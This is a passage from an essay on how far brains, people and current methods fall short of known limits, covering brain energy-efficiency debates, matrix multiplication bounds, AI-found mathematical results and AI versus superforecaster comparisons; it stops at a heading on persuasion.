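Cannell put the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, within a factor of ten or so of the total.

The best-known reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts the Landauer limit but rejects all three additions to it. A device may need 50 times kT ln 2 to hold a bit safely, but it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers with at most 16 erasures, using about 1/20,000 of the energy Cannell allowed for a synapse. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever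 stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

Other critics tested the model of wires against real ones. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a calculation for 100 metres of thick coaxial cable. If a transmitter sends 1 watt into one end, 0.906 watts turn to heat along the way. In theory the cable can carry 160 billion bits a second, so it loses 5.7 × 10^−12 joules per bit, or 5.7 × 10^−17 joules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lowest figure for a wire was 10^−14 joules per bit per millimetre, about 180 times more. The physicist Steven Byrnes added that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises almost everywhere at once, so its segments do not copy bits from one to the next.

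Cannell replied that the claim covered only conventional computers, which discard information at each step and lose the energy that represents it, and agreed that the essay should have said so more consistently. No one knows whether engineers can ever make reversible computers practical. Cannell considered superconducting wires and light signals unsuitable for the short connections inside a chip. The organiser of the prize contest had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but became much more sceptical after reading the entries and thought the model of wires was probably invalid.

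The critics showed that the brain is not near a thermodynamic limit, but machines built with known methods may still be unable to use much less energy than the brain. The calculation uses a cable more than two centimetres thick, so it doesn't show that a wire a few nanometres wide could do as well. Existing chips also use more energy per operation than the brain, unless the brain computes far less than Carlsmith's central estimate.

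Energy may also be the wrong thing to measure. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that birds fly very efficiently, but planes running on cheap fuel cross the Atlantic much faster. Cannell estimated that chips would need about 1,000 watts to run one copy of a brain-sized network, and another commenter estimated that this electricity would cost $2,000 a year. This is far less than most wages in rich countries, so a machine that did the work of a skilled employee could use 50 times as much energy as a brain and still be cheap.

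### Speed and size

Nerve signals travel at up to 100 metres a second, and signals in wires travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres a second. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips run at a billion or more cycles a second. Chips are about a million times faster on both measures.

Neither brains nor chips are near a physical limit on speed. According to *Does a label survive the loop?*, a system with energy kT at body temperature needs at least 3.9 × 10^−14 seconds to change from one distinct state to another. A typical chip's cycle, a billionth of a second, is 26,000 times longer, and the interval between a neuron's fastest signals is 26 billion times longer. A system with more energy can change state faster.

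Cannell argued that the brain is slow because speed generates heat. Power use rises in proportion to how often the components switch, so a brain running a thousand times faster would use about 10,000 watts instead of 10. At a million times its present speed, it would use 10 million watts and become hotter than the surface of the sun. But this applies only to a brain-sized machine without strong cooling. A commenter calculated that water could carry away 400 million watts if it flowed at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, entering just above freezing and leaving at boiling point.

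A machine can also be much larger than a brain. A signal at 100 metres a second takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In the same time, a signal in a wire could travel 225 kilometres. Opposite ends of a half-kilometre data centre can therefore exchange signals hundreds of times faster than opposite sides of a brain. The Frontier supercomputer uses as much power as a million brains but does about 1,700 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain.

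Memory and data movement can keep a machine with faster parts from thinking faster. Cannell estimated that the brain's synapses store about 10^15 bits, or 125,000 gigabytes. A B200 holds about 190 gigabytes, so it would take roughly 650 of them to store that much, although one could do the brain's computing by Carlsmith's central estimate. When a large network is split across many chips, they spend much of their time moving data. Cannell therefore expected such a group of chips to run many copies of the network at about human speed, rather than one copy hundreds of times faster.

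Cannell also argued that a machine could not finish a task in many fewer steps than the brain. People recognise what they see in 0.1 to 1 second, and each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for only 10 to 100 successive steps. The brain compensates by doing a great deal in each. Byrnes objected that this shows only that brains are good at methods with few steps. A method that needed 1,000 successive steps per image would take the brain 10 seconds, which is too slow for an animal even if the method needed much less computing overall, but a chip could run it easily.

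### Ten bits a second

The rate at which people take in or produce information seems much lower than any of these figures. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected estimates of this rate for many tasks in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports that they found typing, movement, perception and memory all come to about 10 bits a second.

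A person's information rate on a task is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that they remove each second, measured in bits. A fast typist who writes 120 words a minute presses about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. A Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, which amount to 65 bits because 2^65 is about 4 × 10^19. The best blindfold solvers memorise and solve a scrambled Cube in around 12 seconds, which gives about 5 bits a second.

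*Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) puts the total input from the senses at around 10 million bits a second, a million times the rate of behaviour. People act at similar rates in tasks that use different senses and muscles, so the bottleneck probably lies inside the brain. If so, electrodes that read brain signals would not make people much faster, because people would still have to form each thought before a machine could read it.

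However, the result depends on what counts as part of the task. Blinking, twitching or pressing a key slightly harder does not change the text, so none of these count. But a typist also sits upright, moves ten fingers accurately and perhaps listens for the phone. Including the information needed to do all this would give a much higher rate.

The rate also measures the brain's output, not the computing behind it. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, however well they play. Finding the few important bits among 10 million may take a lot of computing, so a low output rate does not mean that the brain wastes most of its computing.

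The brain's energy use is a poor measure of how hard someone is thinking. A brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than one at rest, according to a review of brain-scanning studies described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). The studies measured glucose consumption and blood flow. Most of the brain's 20 watts goes to keeping it ready and running, whatever the person is doing.

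Machines already produce output much faster than people. A language model that writes 50 words, or about 300 characters, a second produces about 300 bits a second if its text is as hard to predict as a person's. That is 30 times the typist's rate, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

How efficiently people use their brain's computing power depends on the task. Someone who takes 100 seconds to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper has used about 10^17 operations by Carlsmith's central estimate, while a chip needs only one. Cannell accepted that the brain is very inefficient at such arithmetic, which evolution never selected for, and based the case that the brain is efficient mainly on vision. For most other kinds of thinking, nobody knows the minimum computation required, because it depends on algorithms that people may not have found yet.

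## Mathematics and algorithms: measuring a gap when the optimum is unknown

For some calculations, mathematicians can put upper and lower bounds on the least work required, as they did with the Rubik's Cube. The best known method gives the upper bound, and a proof that every method needs at least a certain number of steps gives the lower bound. The two bounds eventually became equal for the Cube, but a gap remains for most problems.

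The headroom is at most the distance between the bounds. A better method lowers the upper bound, which shows that people had been doing worse than they could. The distance also shrinks when a better proof raises the lower bound, in which case people were closer to the optimum than anyone knew.

### Multiplying small matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Suppose the first has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The ordinary method works out four numbers, ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which takes eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the German mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that nobody could manage with fewer than eight. He found a way to do it with seven:

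- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four answers are p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, p₃ + p₅, p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. For example, p₃ + p₅ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh) = af + bh.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. It still saves work on large matrices, because the entries can themselves be matrices, and multiplying two large matrices takes far longer than adding them. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

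In 1971 Shmuel Winograd, and separately John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr, proved that seven is the minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. The table shows how much is still unknown for slightly larger matrices. The coefficients are the numbers by which a method multiplies the entries before adding them. Strassen's method uses only 1, −1 and 0.

| Matrices | Ordinary method | Best known method | Proved lower bound |
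|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 3, whole-number coefficients | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 3, fractions allowed | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| 4 × 4, complex numbers allowed | 64 | 48 | 34 |

Julian Laderman found the method with 23 multiplications in 1976, and Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that every method needs at least 19. Those bounds then stayed the same for more than two decades, according to *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F2* (2026). During 2026 several groups raised the lower bound for arithmetic modulo 2, in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In October, Tomar raised it to 23, the number Laderman's method uses, in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026).

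Tomar's proof is largely a search. Each multiplication in such a method takes a sum of entries from the first matrix and multiplies it by a sum of entries from the second. Modulo 2, each of the first matrix's nine entries is either in the sum or not, which allows 2⁹ − 1 = 511 nonempty sums. A method with 22 multiplications would use 22 different ones, and there are about 2 × 10^38 ways to choose them. Tomar proved limits on how many of the 22 can come from any family of related sums, which left 75,327,600 sets, counting sets that are equivalent by symmetry once. A computer then checked each set and found that none could be completed into a working method. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, confirmed the result.

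Any method with whole-number coefficients also works modulo 2, so it needs at least 23 multiplications. A method with a coefficient of ½ might need fewer, because it has no equivalent modulo 2, where halving would mean dividing by zero.

Strassen's method, with 49 multiplications, remained the best general method for 4 × 4 matrices until 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one with 48. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic checker keeps only the methods that give the right product, as Mentat's *Strassen, minus one* describes. The 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers. For arithmetic modulo 2, an earlier DeepMind program found a method with 47 multiplications in 2022. Bläser's lower bound for n × n matrices, 2n² + n − 2, gives 34 for 4 × 4, so at most 14 more multiplications could be saved, and possibly none.

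### Large matrices

For large matrices, researchers ask how fast the work grows with the width n. If the work grows like n^ω, ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3. With Strassen's method, doubling the width multiplies the work by seven, which gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. No method can have an exponent below 2, because it has to produce all n² numbers in the answer.

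| Date | Best known exponent | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 2 |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 2 |
| 1986 | 2.48 | 2 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 2 |
| 2014 | 2.37287 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2.37286 | 2 |
| Mid-2026 | 2.371177 | 2 |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 | 2 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 24 November 2026 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

From 1990 to mid-2026, people lowered the best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent by less than 0.005. An unreleased OpenAI model then lowered it by 0.12 in a few weeks. The long plateau, which looked like saturation, came from the method everybody was using. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who set the 2021 record, note that every bound since 1986 had used Strassen's "laser method". In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad family of such methods could never give a bound below about 2.31.

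Much of what mathematicians needed to get further had been available since 1987. That year Strassen studied a small calculation that starts from three numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, three more numbers y₁, y₂, y₃ and a single number c. The task is to find x₁c, x₂c and x₃c, and also the sum x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. This seems to take six multiplications. Strassen showed that when the calculation is nested inside itself many times, the cost grows as if each level took only four. The two halves of the task share the input x, and nobody knew how to get full value from both of them at once. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, prove an inequality for such shared inputs, a version of the main new idea in OpenAI's proof. For this example it gives

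6^(ω/3) ≤ 4

and so ω ≤ 3 × log 4 / log 6, or about 2.3211. This one line beats every record set between 1990 and mid-2026. To get to 9/4, OpenAI's model applied the same idea to the multiplication of polynomials, expressions such as 2 + 3x + x².

Outside mathematicians then proved, in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), that no combination of the new approach's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. In November, OpenAI's model produced a 111-page proof that no method of any kind can. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some method beat 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction. Lean has checked the result, and on 5 December Go Check Yourself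 reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it had rebuilt the Lean proof and confirmed it with two separate checkers.

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have put the mid-2026 record 0.37 above the optimum. The gap was actually 0.12, so they had overestimated the headroom about threefold, but they had made almost no progress in closing the true gap.

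Even when the exponent is known exactly, the minimum number of operations for a particular matrix size can remain very uncertain. According to Maier's summary, the November proof shows that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,024 this is about 3 million, slightly more than the 2.6 million given by an older bound of 2.5n². AlphaEvolve's method, applied recursively five times, takes 48⁵, or about 255 million. The optimum for this size could therefore be up to 86 times lower, and the October proof does not help to find it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the October proof is non-constructive and does not give a size at which the new bound would reduce the number of operations. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given a constructive version.

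### Reaching an optimum that somebody has already proved

In communications, the optimum came first and the methods took decades to catch up. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry with as few errors as the sender likes:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B the range of frequencies the channel covers, and S/N the signal power divided by the noise power. A telephone line covering a range of 3,000 cycles per second, with a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon showed that codes chosen at random come close to this limit on average, so good codes must exist, but the proof gave no practical way to decode one.

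Engineers measure the remaining gap in decibels, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. The figures here are for codes that send two bits for each message bit. Without error correction, keeping errors to one bit in 100,000 takes almost nine times the minimum energy. The code on the Voyager space probes of 1977 needed about two and a half times the minimum. In 1993 a French group led by Claude Berrou got within about half a decibel of the minimum, or 12%, with turbo codes. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code that, with unlimited block length, would come within 0.0045 decibels, or 0.1%. In a simulation with blocks of ten million bits, a slightly simpler code came within 0.04 decibels, or about 1%.

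Chung's codes belong to a type that Robert Gallager described in the early 1960s, when computers were too slow to make much use of them. Most researchers ignored them for 30 years. Closing the last fraction of a decibel also requires long blocks, which cause delay, since a phone call would take more than a minute to fill a block of ten million bits.

People with no training also come close to a known optimum when they try to draw the shortest tour, a closed route that visits every point on a page once. In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod tested this with 10 and 20 points. The participants' tours were close to the best known ones and, on average, better than 99.9% of random tours. Three well-known computer shortcuts for the problem did about ten times worse than the participants.

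Twenty points allow about 6 × 10^16 different tours, but the shortest tour never crosses itself, so it must visit the outermost points in order around the edge. Ten points allow 181,440 tours, of which only 72 visit the edge points in order if eight points lie on the edge, and 15,120 do if five lie there. MacGregor and Ormerod proposed that the difficulty depends on how many points lie inside the edge, not on the total, and both of their experiments supported this.

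Later studies with more points have generally found larger gaps between people and the optimum. On very large maps the optimum is unknown, but programs can bracket its length between a lower bound and the length of the best tour found. In 2013 Keld Helsgaun's program found a tour of 1.9 million towns and cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, according to a lower bound from another program.

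### Points at a distance of one

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős got more pairs from the grid by shrinking it so that a more common distance between its points became 1. In a grid of whole-number coordinates, a point has 12 neighbours at a distance of 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², and 32 at a distance of √1105, because 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four different ways.

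The number of neighbours grows with the size of the grid, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3). According to OpenAI (2026), neither the lower nor the upper bound had improved much since then.

The model replaced the whole numbers in Erdős's grid with richer number systems that become more complicated as the number of points grows. This gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof, and working out its example gives a δ of only about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote it, soon raised this to 0.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack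 on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. At that rate the average number of neighbours doubles each time the number of points grows by a factor of about 2 × 10^21. The conjecture is settled, but the best possible exponent is known only to lie between 1.014 and 1.333.

Thomas Bloom explains in the same paper why people had missed it. Few mathematicians would have spent a lot of time on the problem, seriously tried to disprove something Erdős had always believed, thought other number systems worth exploring, and also known enough about a distant branch of number theory to see that its existing results were sufficient. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can pursue unpromising approaches for longer than mathematicians without being overwhelmed.

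Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

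Gowers also suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a hint of k bits can try all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers puts the difficulty at roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time it takes to finish the proof with the hint. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, then to generalise Erdős's grid, and then to use a series of ever larger number systems. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short, though he calls this speculation. If so, by his measure the experts were not far from the answer, even though the problem had been open for 80 years.

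### Three inputs with one output

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a formula stretches a tiny region around each point, and it is zero where the formula squashes the region flat. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the formula can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output. This is true for a single variable, because a curve with a constant slope is a straight line.

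On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the formula:

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
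- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a page of school algebra or a few seconds on a computer to confirm. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Take x = 0, y = 0 and z = −1/4. Every term but one vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0).
2. Take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2.
3. This gives u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

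Both inputs give the same output, so the formula has no inverse and the conjecture is false. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives that output.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao remarks that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Its three formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have 1,299 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the three formulas together have only 360 to adjust.

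With hindsight, Tao could build the example from school mathematics. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics split into three linear factors, any of which could be the original linear expression, so three different pairs give the same cubic, ignoring constant factors. A small change to one pair still gives a different cubic, provided that the two expressions have no root in common. The remaining difficulty was to find a set of such pairs that matches ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found one by calculation but still had no fully satisfying explanation of why it works.

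The answer fits on three lines, so its length does not explain this gap, and a blind search would not have found it. Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes mathematicians' 87 years of partial results and failed proofs. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### Proofs and searches

The lower bound for matrix multiplication is the clearest case of a proof that people could not find. Nobody could find it by chancing on a formula, because it has to rule out every faster method at once, and in more than 50 years nobody had raised the lower bound on the exponent above 2. AlphaEvolve's saving of one multiplication is closer to the other extreme, because a checker can test a proposed method immediately, so progress depended mostly on generating good candidates.

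Two results that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 fall between these cases. Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best plan when every limit is a simple sum, such as the cheapest diet with enough of each nutrient. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but their number of steps grew with the number of digits in the data. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, by the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, describes the new method, whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the size of the problem.

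The other result is a counterexample to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and one popular method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a short route always exists, with a length limited by some fixed power of the size of the problem. OpenAI's model showed that some solids have no such route, so a method that only follows edges can take too long in the worst case. Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved an upper bound in 1992 that grows somewhat faster than any fixed power. That bound was already the right kind, and the better one people hoped for over the next 34 years does not exist.

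### Counting solved problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which a model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

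The 372 results show that mathematicians had left a lot undone, but not how close anyone is to a ceiling. If next year's model solves 800 of the same problems, we will know there was more headroom, but still not how much is left. The 3,600 or so failures are just as hard to interpret, because some of those problems might be solved with a second prompt and others might stay unsolved for centuries.

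The count also doesn't separate ability from the attention the problems have received. Nobody has given the same 4,000 problems to human experts with a fixed amount of time for each, and many may never have had a serious attempt. Attempts have also become cheap. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that finding solutions to ten open problems cost about $2,000, roughly a week's pay for an American professor. That figure covers only the successes, and people still had to prepare the manuscripts with the model's help.

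A count can also miss results that nobody had listed. The November proof about matrices includes a lower bound for checking whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bound settles a question open since the 1970s, and that OpenAI did not notice until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

Even a perfect mathematician might not solve all 4,000 problems. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Other open problems may also be impossible to prove or disprove from these axioms, and no general procedure can identify all such problems.

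## Forecasting and persuasion: a disputed case of human performance near the limit

If the result of next year's election depends partly on chance, no amount of intelligence can predict it with certainty. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this idea to predict where AI would fail to overtake people. They argue that trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting geopolitical events and in persuading others to act against their own interest.

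They argue that machines win at chess because people are slow. They think speed matters little in most real tasks, and that people can build narrow automated tools for the exceptions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. They expect forecasting and persuasion to have a high "irreducible error", which is error caused by chance in the events themselves.

The prediction is quite narrow. It compares AI with trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, and not with an average person working alone. On persuasion, it covers only acts against the listener's own interest. The paper criticises an earlier evaluation for testing whether AI models could get people to believe a claim, which requires no sacrifice, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. It also predicts only that AI will not "meaningfully" outperform people, without naming a margin, and admits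 it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

### Why a perfect forecaster still makes errors

Researchers often evaluate forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

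Suppose an event really has a 70% chance, and a perfect forecaster says 70%. If it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if not, it is 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on skill.

| True chance | Perfect forecaster | Forecaster who is 10 points off |
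|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |
| Average | 0.169 | 0.179 |

Large differences in skill therefore look small in Brier scores and are hard to tell from luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noticeably worse forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

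Researchers can only bound the irreducible error, because each event happens only once and its true probability is never recorded. Over many questions, a perfect forecaster would do at least as well as anyone else, so the irreducible error can't be higher than the lowest error anyone achieves. It could be much lower, even zero.

### Superforecasters, the public and markets

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly scored among the best in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI models on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about future events. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. The public's median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, just behind the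 superforecasters, to 22nd as models improved.

The irreducible error on these questions is therefore at most about 0.081. Superforecasters had removed at least two-thirds of the error of someone who always says 50%, and a better forecaster may be able to remove up to a third more. Being 14 percentage points off on every question would add about 0.02 to a perfect score, which is the size of the model's extra error.

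Superforecasters do about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from such markets and similar websites, and forecasters can see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 people, groups and programs that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median and a program by the company Cassi AI came close.

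### AI forecasters in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi, writes its own sub-questions, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 submissions ranked above them on questions generated automatically from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices.

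The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so they and the AI systems have answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with a human score that is no longer updated. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it also reports a complaint that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

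The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer test, in which people and programs answer the same questions. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions. They had three days for each one and could discuss it with each other. The ten best bots on a separate set of questions forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the score for a yes-or-no question as

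100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the people did better. The last column converts each average score into a probability.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for an outcome to which people gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
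| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to separate from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places in summer, down from nine in spring.

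A bot has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about 50 questions that is open to people and programs. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that in July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer event. On 20 August a bot was leading with 661 points to the best human's 621 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI victory. One win in such a short tournament is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other results.

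Human forecasts are improving too, with help from AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a study of 991 people whose forecasts became 24% to 28% more accurate when they had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people only "simple automated tools", which doesn't describe a modern AI assistant.

### How much better could a forecaster be?

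So far the results fit the prediction, because AI has caught up with the best people but not clearly passed them. The results would look the same, though, if AI were still improving and about to pass them.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. The study found that the markets' typical error was just 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models on American football games, and 6% smaller on box office takings. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather.

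Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. In the football data, the best forecasts beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions concern world affairs, professionals beat it by 0.13. A limit estimated from sport would therefore have been far too pessimistic for geopolitics. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection by repeating the analysis using only games between a winning team and a losing one, and the markets still had only a small advantage.

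Alexander also made three rough estimates of the ceiling. Each imagines events that a market puts at 50% and that then happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would have given them on average:

- 54%, if it improved on top human forecasters by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study
- 56%, if it improved on them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on ordinary professionals
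- 62%, if it improved on them by as much as chess engines have improved on people

If the AI's probabilities match how often events happen, its Brier score on such questions is half of one minus that average. The three estimates give scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market, so even the most optimistic leaves about three-quarters of the error. Alexander and Reeves therefore disagree less than it seems about how much evenly balanced questions depend on chance. They differ over whether forecasters can remove a few per cent of the error or a quarter of it, and it is unclear from the prediction which of these would be "meaningful".

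Questions about elections and wars within a few months may also be unrepresentative of forecasting in general. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to test it on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Persuasion: AI against paid experts

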